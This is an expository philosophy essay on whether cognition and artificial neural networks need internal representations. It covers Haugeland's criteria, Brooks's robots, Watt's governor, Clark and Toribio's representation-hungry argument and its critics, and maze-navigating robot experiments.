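# Representation-hungry cognition and whether neural networks need internal representations to be explained

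## Internal representations and the systems that seem to work without them

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands in for something else and thereby guides the system's behaviour. Someone who plans tomorrow's walk to avoid a flooded path has, on the usual account, something in the head that stands in for the flood. Ryder notes in *Problems of representation I* (2009) that virtually every theory in psychology and cognitive science relies on some notion of this sort. Around 1990, though, several roboticists and philosophers began to argue that the notion explained far less than people supposed. Their position, anti-representationalism, is that cognition is best explained without internal representations. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio answered that some tasks are "representation-hungry", meaning that they seem to require internal representations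 because they concern absent things or categories whose members share no simple physical feature.

Does that answer hold up, and does it carry over to artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind current AI? Can we explain what these networks do without attributing internal representations to them? The question matters in practice because researchers look inside trained networks and report states "for" a landmark, a sentiment or the language of a text, and some hope to detect deception in the same way. Each such report assumes that the state stands in for the thing named. If the state only happens to vary with that thing and the network doesn't use it, the state is a poor guide to what the network will do next.

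### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as the ink on a paper map of a town. The content is what the representation is about, or how it represents that thing, for example that the church stands north of the river. The two have different properties. The paper is flat and weighs a few grams, but that doesn't mean the town is flat or weighs a few grams. A screen can carry the same content in a different vehicle. The content can also be false while the ink is undamaged, as when the map shows a bridge that a flood has swept away.

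A map also has a reader, but a state inside a brain or a machine has no reader in the same sense, so other parts of the system have to use it. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, therefore counts three things in any case of representation: the thing represented, the state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on that information. The steam engine discussed below is supposed to show that the user can be as simple as a valve.

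How much more should the word demand? The philosopher John Haugeland gave an influential answer in 1991. On that account a system has representations when it meets three conditions:

1. It coordinates its behaviour with features of the world that are not always reliably present to it.
2. It copes with their absence by having something else stand in for them and guide its behaviour in their place.
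3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, in which a range of related states can stand in, systematically, for a range of different things.

A plant that turns its leaves to follow the sun fails the first test for internal representation, because sunlight reaches it throughout the movement and can steer it directly, so nothing needs to stand in for the sun. Gastric juices are the other standard exclusion. When they flow before a meal, they prepare the stomach for food that has not arrived, so perhaps they do stand in for it in a sense. But they don't belong to a wider scheme like map-making, in which someone who can draw one bridge can draw another elsewhere. The stomach has no comparable way to produce a related state for a related situation.

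These conditions set aside a much weaker idea, that anything with beliefs must contain representations. Ryder separates belief from representation by using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of belief. Suppose a dog's owner calls "Walkies!" and the dog runs to fetch its leash. On Dennett's view, it is correct to say that the dog believes a walk is coming, because attributing this belief to the dog predicts what it does. But a different inner condition could in principle produce the behaviour each time, so a true report of a belief does not by itself show that any identifiable inner state represents the walk. The dispute about representations is over whether such states exist and whether explanations need them.

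### Robots, legs and a steam engine

Many robots of the 1970s and early 1980s repeated a fixed cycle of building a model of the room from sensor readings, computing a plan inside the model, and carrying the plan out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots without the central model. One had three layers of control, each a complete link from sensing to movement. The lowest, *avoid*, took sonar readings, stopped the robot when something was directly ahead, and moved it away from anything that came close. With this layer alone, the robot sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then retreated. The next layer, *wander*, produced a new heading about every ten seconds, which the avoidance machinery combined with its own push away from obstacles. The top layer, *explore*, looked for a distant place and steered the robot towards it, overriding the wandering and correcting the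 course after detours around obstacles. Brooks got each layer working before adding the next. The layers shared no description of the room. Brooks's maxim was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can take another sonar reading to find out where the wall is.

Still, the robot is weaker evidence against representation than its reputation suggests. To resume its course after a detour, the explore layer must keep some trace of where it was heading, and that trace looks at least a little like a stand-in. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes a later clarification in which Brooks denies that his original paper advocated no representation at all. He was rejecting traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, and he wrote that there can be "representations which are partial models of the world".

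*Heterogeneous Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior*, an early paper by Randall Beer, Hillel Chiel and Leon Sterling, describes a simulated insect loosely based on the American cockroach, with six legs, two antennae, and touch, chemical and wind sensors. The researchers designed its nervous system by hand. In later work, Beer and John Gallagher used an evolutionary search to design the nervous system instead. Each leg had a network of five simulated neurons. Three drove the leg (foot up or down, swing forward, swing back), and the other two had no assigned function. A sensor measured the leg's angle. The search began with random connection strengths, scored each controller by how far it moved the body forward, and bred new controllers from the better ones.

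Controllers that always had the sensor during evolution came to rely on it, with the leg's own movement triggering the next phase of the step. Those that never had it generated the stepping rhythm themselves. When the sensor was available only some of the time, evolution produced controllers that could walk without its signal but walked better with it. Beer analysed the network and body as two coupled dynamical systems, meaning that the state of each changes continuously according to mathematical laws and affects how the other changes. On this analysis, the network and body produce the walk together, and no state of the five neurons needs to represent anything.

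The controllers that coped with a missing sensor are harder to classify as non-representational, because their inner rhythm carries on in place of the absent signal. This is close to what Haugeland's first two conditions describe. It is much more doubtful that they meet the third, which requires a general scheme, since they have only five neurons that do one thing. The case for calling the controllers non-representational therefore rests heavily on the third condition, and anyone who thinks that condition is too strict will not accept the insect as an example of a system that works without representations.

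The most discussed example is the governor of James Watt's steam engine, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered in 1995 as a "landmark for models of cognition" (quoted by Bechtel). The engine turns a heavy flywheel, whose speed must stay steady although the load and the steam pressure vary. Van Gelder first imagines a computational solution, in which a device measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, the device measures the steam pressure, calculates the required change in pressure, calculates how far to move the throttle valve, and moves it. It then repeats the process. Such a device contains many representations, such as its figures for the speed and the pressure.

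Watt's device has no figures in it. The flywheel drives a vertical spindle, and from the spindle hang two hinged arms with a metal ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outward and upward. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle, so the rising arms partly close the valve, less steam gets through, and the engine slows. When it runs too slowly the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder gives an equation for the arms:

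d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The left side is the acceleration of the arm angle. At a steady speed the arms settle at a constant angle, so the acceleration and the friction term are both zero, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). Each speed above a minimum therefore has its own angle. If the arms are half a metre long, they settle at roughly 38 degrees when the spindle turns at about 48 revolutions a minute, and at roughly 57 degrees when it turns at about 57. This correspondence makes it tempting to say that the angle represents the speed.

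Van Gelder calls the temptation misleading for four reasons, and Bechtel answers each. One reason is that the notion of representation has no explanatory use here, because standard accounts of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the absence of the word doesn't show that the notion is useless. The accounts do say that the arms rise with the speed and that the valve closes because the arms rise. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into a form the linkage could use.

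Van Gelder also points out that a mere correlation between angle and speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but says that the angle does represent the speed because the valve uses the angle, as Watt designed it to.

Van Gelder also denies that there is a proper correlation between arm angle and engine speed. In the equation, the speed at a given moment determines the arms' acceleration, given their current angle and motion, but not the angle itself. If the load suddenly drops and the engine speeds up, the arms are still low for a moment, at an angle that matches the earlier speed, and the valve is already responding to that angle. For Bechtel, the angle is then a representation that is late and somewhat wrong, and any decent theory of representation has to allow for wrong ones.

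Van Gelder thinks the deepest reason is that, at every instant, engine speed affects the arm angle and the arm angle, through the valve, affects engine speed. He concludes that representation is "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply" to such a relation. Bechtel thinks this mutual influence is compatible with representation, because one thing can stand in for another while the two are coupled, and can guide a response that changes the thing it stands in for.

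Bechtel has the stronger case if representing something just means carrying information about it for a user. But the governor fails Haugeland's first condition, because the engine's speed acts on the arms at every moment, much as sunlight acts on the plant, so nothing is absent that would need a stand-in. The two sides mostly agree about how the governor works but disagree about how strictly to define "representation", and further study of steam engines won't settle that. Ryder distinguishes whether a system contains representations from whether mentioning them improves an explanation. Someone could side with Bechtel on the first question and van Gelder on the second.

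The governor is also a poor guide to harder tasks, because it regulates a quantity that is always present. Bechtel accepts that low-level representations of this kind are far from the concepts and symbols in most cognitive theories, and cites Clark and Toribio for the view that long-range planning needs something more because the things planned for are not present. Van Gelder did not reject all representation either. He and Robert Port wrote in an introduction that the states and trajectories of a dynamical system may have representational status. Others have rejected representation more broadly. Enactivism, which began with a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, treats cognition as the activity of a living body engaged with its surroundings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the original form of the theory holds that this activity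 involves neither building representations of the world nor any kind of computation, and its versions are still developing.

### Neural networks and the search for meaning inside them

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of many small, similar steps, carried out by units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and −3. The total is −2, and under a common rule that replaces negative totals with zero, the unit outputs 0. If the second input had been 0 instead of 1, it would have output 1. A unit's output is called its activation, and other units take it as input. Units are usually arranged in layers, and the layers between the network's input and its output are called hidden layers.

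The weights start out random, and training sets them without anyone choosing what any hidden unit should respond to. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions the network performs well, often even on examples that were not used in training. The weights then normally stay fixed during use, while the activations change with every input.

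A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. The network receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers transform these lists one after another, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to write a paragraph. Developers train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

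The model's weights were set by training, not by a programmer, so even the developers cannot simply look up how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to find out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's mechanistic branch as a search for the parts of a trained network and how they interact to produce its behaviour. Researchers switch parts off, or copy activations from one run into another, and observe the effect on the output. A working assumption of the field is that the basic parts are "features". Early work on image networks suggested that a single unit might encode a visual property such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Many researchers now think that networks often spread a feature over many units, as a direction in the space of possible activations. On this view, different features lie along nearly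 perpendicular directions, so the same units can serve many features.

The word "feature" blurs the distinction, clear in the map example, between a vehicle and its content. Williams and colleagues point out that it sometimes means a piece of the network, such as a unit or a direction (a vehicle), and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge (a content). Asking what a language model represents (facts about real objects, for instance, or only facts about how words occur together) is different from asking which of its states do the representing. A researcher can therefore locate a direction precisely and still be wrong about what it represents.

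Weights, as well as activations, are candidates for the vehicle of representation. Bechtel notes that researchers have used the word "representation" both for patterns of activation on hidden units, which are the network's current activity, and for weights, which store what it has learned. Whether weights count as representations depends on how strict the criteria are.

Machine learning practitioners also use the word loosely, often calling any intermediate pattern of activations a "representation", whether or not it has a clear job of encoding anything. In that sense every neural network with a hidden layer has representations, and an anti-representationalist can accept this without changing their position. Williams and colleagues suspect that people chose the word because they assume such patterns do carry information the network can exploit. That assumption is the one in dispute, and the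 loose usage makes it easy to miss. Even an untrained network with random weights has "representations" in every hidden layer, though training has not yet fitted its later layers to use them.

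## The argument that some tasks are representation-hungry

Brooks's robots and Watt's governor respond to things that are acting on them at the time. In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Clark and Toribio accepted that such systems might work without internal representations, but they thought anti-representationalists had concluded far too much from them. People and animals also deal with things they aren't currently sensing, and a robot that backs away from walls does little to explain how they do this.

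### Absent targets and abstract targets

Clark and Toribio count a task as representation-hungry if it meets either of two conditions:

1. The task involves "reasoning about absent, non-existent, or counterfactual states of affairs".
2. The agent has to be "selectively sensitive to parameters whose ambient physical manifestations are complex and unruly".

Besides deliberate thought, "reasoning" here includes keeping track of something and preparing for something that has not happened yet, as Degenaar and Myin note in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014).

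An absent target sends the agent no usable signal at the time. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026) gives the example of buying beans today for tomorrow morning's coffee. The shopper can see the shelves and packets, which guide each step through the supermarket, but the coffee the trip is for doesn't exist yet. So a representation-hungry task can be practical. Most people would call numbers abstract, but they also count as absent because they never send anyone a signal.

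Clark and Toribio call a category "abstract" when its members can be sensed but share no distinguishing physical feature. Their example is picking out all and only the Pope's belongings. The Pope's ring, robes and staff differ in shape, colour and material, and an identical ring belonging to a bishop doesn't count, so a detector for gold or white cloth wouldn't work. The system has to group very different inputs together, and Clark and Toribio think the obvious way to do that is for all of them to produce the same inner state, which later processing can use.

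Their best-known example involves macaques. When macaques fight, the support of a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and such females tend to support the animals that groom them. A macaque therefore benefits from avoiding a contest with an animal it has seen grooming one of these females. Macaques often do avoid such contests long after the grooming has stopped, when both the grooming and the fight in which the female might step in are absent. High rank may also show itself in many different ways, which would make it abstract. Clark and Toribio conclude that a good explanation will, on the face of it, need representations of positions in the hierarchy and stored knowledge of past grooming.

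They do not number their premises, but one can set the argument out as follows:

1. In the celebrated cases of behaviour without internal representations, signals from the target can guide the behaviour directly.
2. In a representation-hungry task, signals from the target cannot do this, because the target is absent or abstract.
3. People and animals nevertheless succeed at many such tasks, so something else must guide them.
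4. On the face of it, what guides them is an inner state that stands in for the absent target, or one that all the varied signals from an abstract target produce.
5. Anti-representationalists have not yet explained this success in any other way.
6. Therefore the celebrated cases do not support the general claim that cognition is best explained without internal representations, and for representation-hungry tasks internal representations are, for now, the natural explanation.

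Beer's simulated insect, which could walk without its sensor's signal, is a partial exception to premise 1, but it may not help the anti-representationalist much. If its inner rhythm counts as a stand-in, then the insect does use a representation. If the rhythm doesn't count, the insect shows only that a system can cope with one very simple kind of absence without a stand-in.

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is also open to doubt. A target that sends no usable signal may still have left traces elsewhere, such as an airport sign pointing to a cathedral sixty kilometres away. Facchin rejects the assumption that the surroundings generally provide no such information, calling it the "informational unavailability presupposition".

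### A modest notion of representation

Clark and Toribio adopt Haugeland's three conditions for representation, which require a stand-in that belongs to a general scheme, and they consider this a modest notion. A pattern spread over many units of a neural network could satisfy it, without sentence-like symbols or a central model of the surroundings. Much of the scepticism about representation in the early 1990s, including Brooks's, was directed at the explicit symbols of traditional AI, and a robot can lack those and still have representations in the modest sense.

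For the same reason, a dynamical model can itself be representational. Consider a robot that rolls towards a lamp and keeps going if somebody switches the lamp off. A quantity x inside the robot sets the compass direction in which it travels, and x changes according to the equation

dx/dt = k s (b − x)

Here b is the compass bearing of the lamp, k is a positive constant, and s is 1 while the lamp shines and 0 when it is dark. In the light, x moves towards b, and if k is 1 per second the gap between them shrinks by about 95 percent in three seconds. When the lamp goes out, the right side of the equation becomes zero, so x keeps its last value and the robot still heads for the lamp. If the lamp had stood further east, x would have settled at a different value. The robot is a dynamical system that the equation describes completely. Yet x represents the direction of the lamp by Haugeland's conditions,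 because it guides the robot in place of an absent signal and its range of possible values corresponds to a range of directions.

Some readers will feel that Haugeland's conditions are too easy to meet, but they do exclude some inner states that affect behavior. The charge in the robot's battery affects how the robot moves, but it does not stand in for the lamp or for anything else that is missing. Ramsey, in *Demands on a representational theory* (2007), warns that researchers increasingly use "representation" for little more than an inner or causally relevant state. On that usage, Ramsey points out, a non-representational account of a mental capacity becomes virtually inconceivable, because any account will mention inner states that make a difference. Clark and Toribio's challenge would also be unfair, since no anti-representationalist could meet it. Facchin objects that Haugeland's third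 condition is circular because its wording refers to a "representational scheme", but one can avoid the word by describing the scheme as a range of related stand-ins.

Clark and Toribio also propose replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system uses representations with a continuum. At one end are systems that respond directly to a physical quantity they can easily sense, such as a plant that follows the sun. Further along are systems that have to rework their input before acting on it, treating physically similar inputs differently and physically different inputs alike. A door that opens when someone breaks a beam of light does almost none of this, while a person who recognises a friend from behind, in a photograph and by voice does a great deal. The more a system has to rework its input, the stronger the case for calling its inner states representations.

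Treating representation as a continuum makes the dispute over the governor somewhat less pressing, because the governor can be placed near the non-representational end. But a single scale is too simple for the two conditions in Clark and Toribio's definition, which can vary separately. The lamp-following robot copes with absence but hardly reworks its input, while someone sorting the Pope's belongings reworks the input heavily even though every object is in view. Clark and Toribio do allow for different types of representation as well as different degrees. A continuum also doesn't settle how far along a system must be before appealing to representations helps explain what it does, which is usually what the two sides are arguing about.

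### Necessity or burden of proof

In *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, Schlosser describes the appeal to representation-hungry cases as a standard reply to radical versions of embodied cognition, whose proponents aim to explain human cognition and agency without representational mental states. Philosophers disagree about how strong this reply is meant to be.

Degenaar and Myin take the argument to rest on two claims, that cognitive activity involving the absent cannot be explained without mental representations and that the same is true of cognitive activity involving the abstract. They reject both, arguing that absence and abstractness give no independent reason to posit representations. Facchin, who also finds this reading in the work of the philosopher Farid Zahnoun, thinks it gets Clark and Toribio wrong. On Facchin's reading, Clark and Toribio make an empirical complaint,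 that their opponents have generalised from overly easy cases. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, likewise treat representation-hungry cognition as a challenge that an enactive theory must meet.

The 1994 text supports Facchin. Clark and Toribio deny that it is "simply inconceivable" that object recognition, counterfactual reasoning and responses to abstract features might receive "some unexpected, representation-free, kind of explanation", so they cannot think representations are necessary by definition. Nor do they claim that, as a matter of fact, no brain does these things without representations. They say only that the need for representations is prima facie, and that the problems the robots solve are "not (yet, at least)" the ones on which a defender of representations should rest the case.

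Still, some people who use the argument have defended the necessity reading that Degenaar and Myin attack. In a 2011 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Degenaar and Myin quote, Wilson and Foglia write that a theory of intelligent behaviour without any representations "faces insuperable difficulties" and cite representation-hungry problems in support. In a 1997 book, Clark later wrote that it is "very hard to see" how a system could reason about abstract properties without a common inner state. This is stronger than the original wording but still short of a claim of necessity.

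Degenaar and Myin's objection also applies beyond the reading they target. If absence and abstractness give no reason to posit representations, they cannot give even a prima facie reason. And if tasks with absent targets are not relevantly different from tasks with present ones, it was reasonable to generalise from the robots after all. So a defender of Clark and Toribio can't answer the objection just by pointing to the words "prima facie".

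Facchin, following Ramsey, puts the burden of proof on the representationalist. Both sides agree that cognition depends on inner states and processes, but the representationalist also claims that some of these represent. Researchers on animal minds already follow a similar rule, Morgan's canon, and do not credit an animal with a sophisticated process if a simpler one would explain its behaviour. Facchin adds that before the linguist Noam Chomsky brought representations back into the study of language, he had to argue, in 1959, that conditioning could not explain how people learn and follow its rules.

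That is fair, but anti-representationalists also make a sweeping claim, that no cognition involves internal representations. Facchin, who holds that view but doesn't defend it in the paper, accepts that it too carries a substantial burden of proof. Clark and Toribio can therefore show that the robots do not support a general anti-representationalism just by pointing out that the robots' tasks differ in a way that matters from much of what people and animals do. The other half of their conclusion, that macaques or people actually use internal representations, is harder to establish because they would have to rule out other explanations case by case, which they don't attempt in their 1994 argument.

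An argument that relies on what opponents have not yet explained can also go out of date. Degenaar and Myin mention a non-representational model of imagined action that Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager published in 2002, and Facchin lists more recent accounts of pretence and mathematical thinking. Facchin concedes that attempts to answer the challenge have not convinced representationalists. Even so, premise 5 is much less secure now than it was in 1994, and anyone who relies on it today has to explain what is wrong with the accounts published since.

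### The charge of circularity

Saying that a dog believes a walk is coming describes the dog, but it doesn't settle whether an inner state that stands in for the walk explains the dog's behavior. *Demands on a representational theory* draws this distinction in general terms. Some theories use representations to explain an ability, while others try to explain representation itself, for instance in memory or imagery, though many do a little of both.

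The circularity charge is that Clark and Toribio's description of the tasks assumes the representations they say are needed to explain them. According to Facchin, Ramsey makes this charge later in the same book. If we characterise representation-hungry tasks in terms such as "thinking" and "reasoning", which already imply representation, explaining them will unsurprisingly seem to require representations. Degenaar and Myin describe the mistake as stipulating first that any capacity for dealing with the absent or the abstract is representational, and then that any inner state involved in exercising the capacity must be representational too.

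Degenaar and Myin say this move creates two problems. First, neuroscience could not provide evidence for or against the claim that an inner state represents, because the claim would follow from a choice of words. Second, the inner states could not explain why the capacity is representational, since they would count as representational only because the capacity does. Ramsey (2015), in *Must Cognition Be Representational?*, similarly worries that defining cognition as whatever involves representations would undermine the representational theory of mind's standing as an empirical theory. On why the move is tempting, Zahnoun (2020) suggests that much of the appeal of thing-like inner representations comes from how people, including cognitive scientists, happen to talk.

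One can test the charge by describing the macaques without such vocabulary. Take a macaque, A, and two others, B and C, that are equally big and strong. A female, F, wins nearly all her contests. Light has reached A's eyes from B grooming F, but never from C grooming her. Two days later, with F nowhere near, A gives way to B over a piece of fruit but stands its ground against C. This description doesn't mention knowledge, memory or reasoning, and it replaces "high-ranking" with winning contests.

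The behaviour still needs explaining. If nothing else sets B and C apart, the earlier scene must have left a lasting difference, either in A or in A's surroundings. This follows from the behaviour itself, without describing it in terms that already assume representations, so the circularity charge fails against the macaque case. Facchin points out more generally that not every representation-hungry task is defined in terms of representations. The charge is stronger against examples like "reasoning about what might have happened", where it is harder to say what the task is without mentioning what the reasoner has in mind.

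But the plain description also supports less than Clark and Toribio wanted, because a lasting effect need not represent its cause. Sunburn, for example, is a lasting effect of yesterday's sun but doesn't stand in for it. A simpler explanation of the macaques might be that A is wary of F, and each time A sees another animal close to F, some of that wariness attaches to the other animal. Facchin cites observations that fit this explanation. Closely affiliated monkeys tend to spend their time in the same places, and dominant monkeys often give signals so clear and stereotyped that untrained human observers can read them. A would then often see B and F together and become wary of B without representing a hierarchy or keeping any record of who groomed whom.

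A defender of the modest notion could answer that the wariness is itself a representation, since it guides A in the absence of F and A could have a different level of it for each member of the troop. The two sides would then be arguing again about how strict the notion should be. An experiment could go further by having A watch F lose badly to a rival while B is somewhere else. If A has only a wariness of B, A should keep avoiding B until new encounters wear the wariness away. If A has one state for the tie between B and F and another for F's rank, and can combine them, A should stop avoiding B almost at once. A chain of associations, from B to F and from F to danger, might produce the same quick change, but those associations would hold much of the information that Clark and Toribio wanted representations to hold. The fact they cite, that the avoidance lasts long after the grooming, is compatible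 with either explanation.

### Redrawing the problem domain

Clark and Toribio's definition may also be too broad. Standard theories of vision hold that many different objects can produce the same image on the retina. If that makes an object abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense, then seeing a wall is a representation-hungry task. Facchin argues that, by the representationalist's own standards, robots that steer around obstacles without internal representations had already handled representation-hungry tasks before anyone posed such tasks as a challenge to anti-representationalists.

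In *Representation hunger* (2025), Grayot narrows the domain of representation-hungry tasks to truly complex cognition. Facchin replies that this "completely misses the mark", because Clark and Toribio spent about two pages saying which tasks they meant, and defined them by absence and abstractness. If they had meant complex or "high-level" cognition, they could have written that, and Clark kept much the same definition in later work. Facchin adds that moving to complex cognition would not save the challenge, since there are already non-representational accounts of pretence, mathematics, imagination and decision making.

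This is convincing as a point about what Clark and Toribio meant. It doesn't count against a reformulated argument, because an argument better than the one from 1994 would still be worth having. The reply about existing accounts is more relevant, but it depends on whether those accounts work. A narrower domain also needs a definition of "complex" that doesn't tacitly mean "requires representations", whereas absence is fairly easy to check by seeing whether the target is sending a signal. Without such a definition, the circularity charge would apply more strongly to the new version than to the macaque case.

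## Whether dealing with absent things requires a stand-in

### A corridor with no cue at the end

Suppose a light flashes at the start of a corridor, on the left or the right equally often. An agent sees the light and walks on, and everything it senses afterwards is the same whichever side the light was on. At the end of the corridor, the agent has to turn towards the side where the light flashed. By then the light sends no signal, so it is an absent target.

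Take an agent whose actions depend only on what it senses at that moment. The junction gives it the same input on every trial, so it turns left with some fixed probability p. In the half of the trials with a left light it succeeds with probability p, and in the other half with probability 1 − p. Its overall success rate is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

No rule from present input to action can beat 50 percent here, however long the agent trains.

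An agent that does better than chance must reach the junction in a different condition after a left light than after a right one. Suppose a switch inside it is on after 80 percent of left lights and 20 percent of right ones. If the agent turns left when the switch is on and right otherwise, it succeeds in 80 percent of trials. In general, let d be the largest gap between how often some condition holds at the junction after a left light and how often it holds after a right one. The best possible success rate is (1 + d)/2. For the switch, d = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives 80 percent. If nothing differs, d = 0 and the best rate is 50 percent.

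So some difference has to persist, but the argument leaves open where. It could be in an inner state, such as a unit of a neural network that stays active. It could be in the body. An agent that twists to the left on seeing the light, and stays twisted, may veer left at the junction even though its motors receive the same command on every trial. Or it could be in the world, if the agent does something on seeing the light that changes what it later senses at the junction.

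### Robots that keep the cue in their position

Some robots solve the problem this way. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, describe a solution for a T-shaped maze in which a marker on one side of the stem shows which way to turn at the top. The robot moves towards the marker while it can see it, then follows the nearer wall, which leads it round the correct corner. The robot responds only to what it currently senses, and its distance from the walls preserves the difference between left and right trials.

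Bovet and Pfeifer's *Emergence of delayed reward learning from sensorimotor coordination* (2005) and Bovet's *Robots with Self-Developing Brains* (2007) belong to the same line of work. Bovet's robots had a general-purpose network that connected all their sensors and motors to one another, with no built-in reflexes and no goal. They learned to solve a maze task that seems to need memory. According to Facchin, they did this without storing the cue, by "encoding" what they needed in their position relative to the walls. A robot cannot work out which cue it has just passed from what it learned on earlier trials, so it must rely on something in the current trial.

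Carvalho and Nolfi tried a harder maze with two successive junctions. Two green markers in the first corridor, each on the left or the right, showed which way to turn at the two junctions. With four possible destinations, a robot that guessed would reach the correct one a quarter of the time. They used an evolutionary search to set the connection strengths in three kinds of controller for simulated robots. The simplest linked the sensors directly to the motors and had no memory. The second added six inner neurons whose activity depended partly on their own previous activity, and the third also connected these neurons to one another.

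The best robot without memory still reached the correct destination in 71.7 percent of trials. When both markers were on the right, it drifted to the right side of the corridor, turned right, came out on the right side of the next corridor and turned right again. When the first marker was on the right and the second on the left, it ended up in the middle. It then also turned right, but in an arc that took it to the left side of the next corridor, where it turned left. Its position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction predicted its destination with 84 percent accuracy.

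The best robots with inner neurons did better, at 92.8 percent without the extra connections and 96.3 percent with them. To see what each robot relied on, Carvalho and Nolfi moved it in mid-trial to a position that normally led to a different destination. The robot without memory and the one with unconnected inner neurons then went to the destination that matched their new position 98 percent of the time. The robot with unconnected neurons had persistent inner states that helped it steer, but its record of the markers was still in its position. The robot with connected neurons still reached its original destination in 60 percent of cases, so it must also have kept a usable trace inside, though only briefly. When the researchers held it still for one second after moving it, it reached its original destination only 20 percent of the time, and after three seconds it never did.

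Making the walls less useful did not by itself lead most robots to rely on inner memory instead. In corridors only 29 centimetres wide, which left little room to drift, most of the evolved robots could reach just one of the four destinations, even when they had inner neurons. But when robots with connected neurons were randomly shoved in half of their trials during the search, the best of them used both inner memory and the walls, and usually recovered from being moved even after a three-second wait.

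### From a persisting state to a representation

Dealing with an absent target therefore requires a persisting state, but a further argument is needed to show that the state is internal, and another to show that it is a representation. In the robots' case, the state is the robot's position in the corridor, which is not internal. By Haugeland's conditions this position arguably counts as a representation, since it guides the robot in place of markers that are out of sight, and different positions correspond to different pairs of markers. Carvalho and Nolfi compare this kind of strategy to crossing two fingers as a reminder to do something. Anti-representationalists can accept that crossed fingers, notes and signposts are representations without giving up their view.

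The other gap is that even a lasting state inside the robot may not be a representation. Suppose each light in the corridor comes with a jolt that bends the robot's axle, so that the robot pulls towards the side of the light once it reaches open space. The bend lasts, depends on which light flashed, and produces the correct turn, but most people would call it damage rather than a representation of the light. Like sunburn, it is a lasting effect that need not stand in for its cause. Similarly, if researchers find that activations in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, track something hidden from view, those activations may not represent it.

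One of the two claims Degenaar and Myin reject, which they call ABSENT, is that dealing with absent things requires representation. Their opening example is a person who has to walk around a sideboard to cross a hallway. After some years somebody removes the sideboard, but the person, distracted or in the dark, still walks in the same curve. If ABSENT were true, removing the sideboard would have made the walk representational. Yet the walker may not have noticed any change, and the same processes may be producing the same steps. Degenaar and Myin say that these processes might only ever have been "responding to" the sideboard, and that removing it gives no reason to redescribe them as "standing in" for it.

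They are right that moving furniture can't by itself change the kind of process going on in someone's head. But they accept that the example fits the opposite view equally well, since if the walk was representational before the move, it still is. A defender of representations can add that in the dark the walker got no signal from the sideboard even while it was there, so the walker was already relying on something else, which may have been a stand-in all along.

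We can't tell from the curve alone which description is right. A path worn around a tree stays curved after the tree is gone, and nobody thinks the path represents the tree. A better test would be to tell the walker in the dark that the sideboard has gone. If they walk straight across at once, news about the sideboard can correct whatever produced the curve, which isn't true of a worn path. If they have to unlearn the curve over several weeks, the comparison with the path is much more apt.

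### Imagination as re-enacted perception

Degenaar and Myin anticipate the objection that the sideboard case is contrived, because avoiding a sideboard normally involves a real one. They turn to visual imagination, where the thing imagined is usually absent, and suggest that imagining a thing may consist in partly re-creating the condition of seeing it. Whether imagining has to involve representations then depends on whether seeing does, so the thing's absence again makes no difference.

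The argument needs a non-representational account of seeing, and several exist. On the sensorimotor account, to see a red patch is to explore it. Each movement of the eyes or head changes the incoming light in a way specific to that patch, and seeing is the skilled use of this pattern rather than building an inner picture. Imagining the patch would then be doing some of the same exploration covertly. There is evidence that imagining resembles seeing in this way. Many of the same brain areas are active in both, people who imagine an object tend to move their eyes as if they were looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image. Degenaar and Myin also have a non-representational explanation of how people can tell seeing from imagining. Unlike what a person imagines, what they see changes when they move and can seize their attention, as a sudden flash does.

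This evidence doesn't favour the non-representational reading, because the standard view, on which seeing builds a representation and imagining reactivates it, predicts the same overlap. Degenaar and Myin acknowledge this, and conclude only that whether imagination is representational depends on whether perception is.

Schlosser doubts even that, because direct perception seems to require the presence of what is perceived. This is a serious difficulty for the sensorimotor account. When someone explores a real patch, the patch supplies half of the process by determining how the light changes as the eye moves. When they imagine the patch, the eye moves but the patch isn't there to determine anything. A persisting state of the person must therefore make this the exploration of a red patch rather than of a blue door. That state guides the person in place of an absent thing, and it is one of many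 such states, because people can imagine doors and horses as well. It comes very close to meeting Haugeland's conditions, much closer than the walker's habit does. So absence does make a difference on the modest notion of representation that Clark and Toribio use. Degenaar and Myin can resist this conclusion by demanding more of a representation, but they must then explain what the state lacks.

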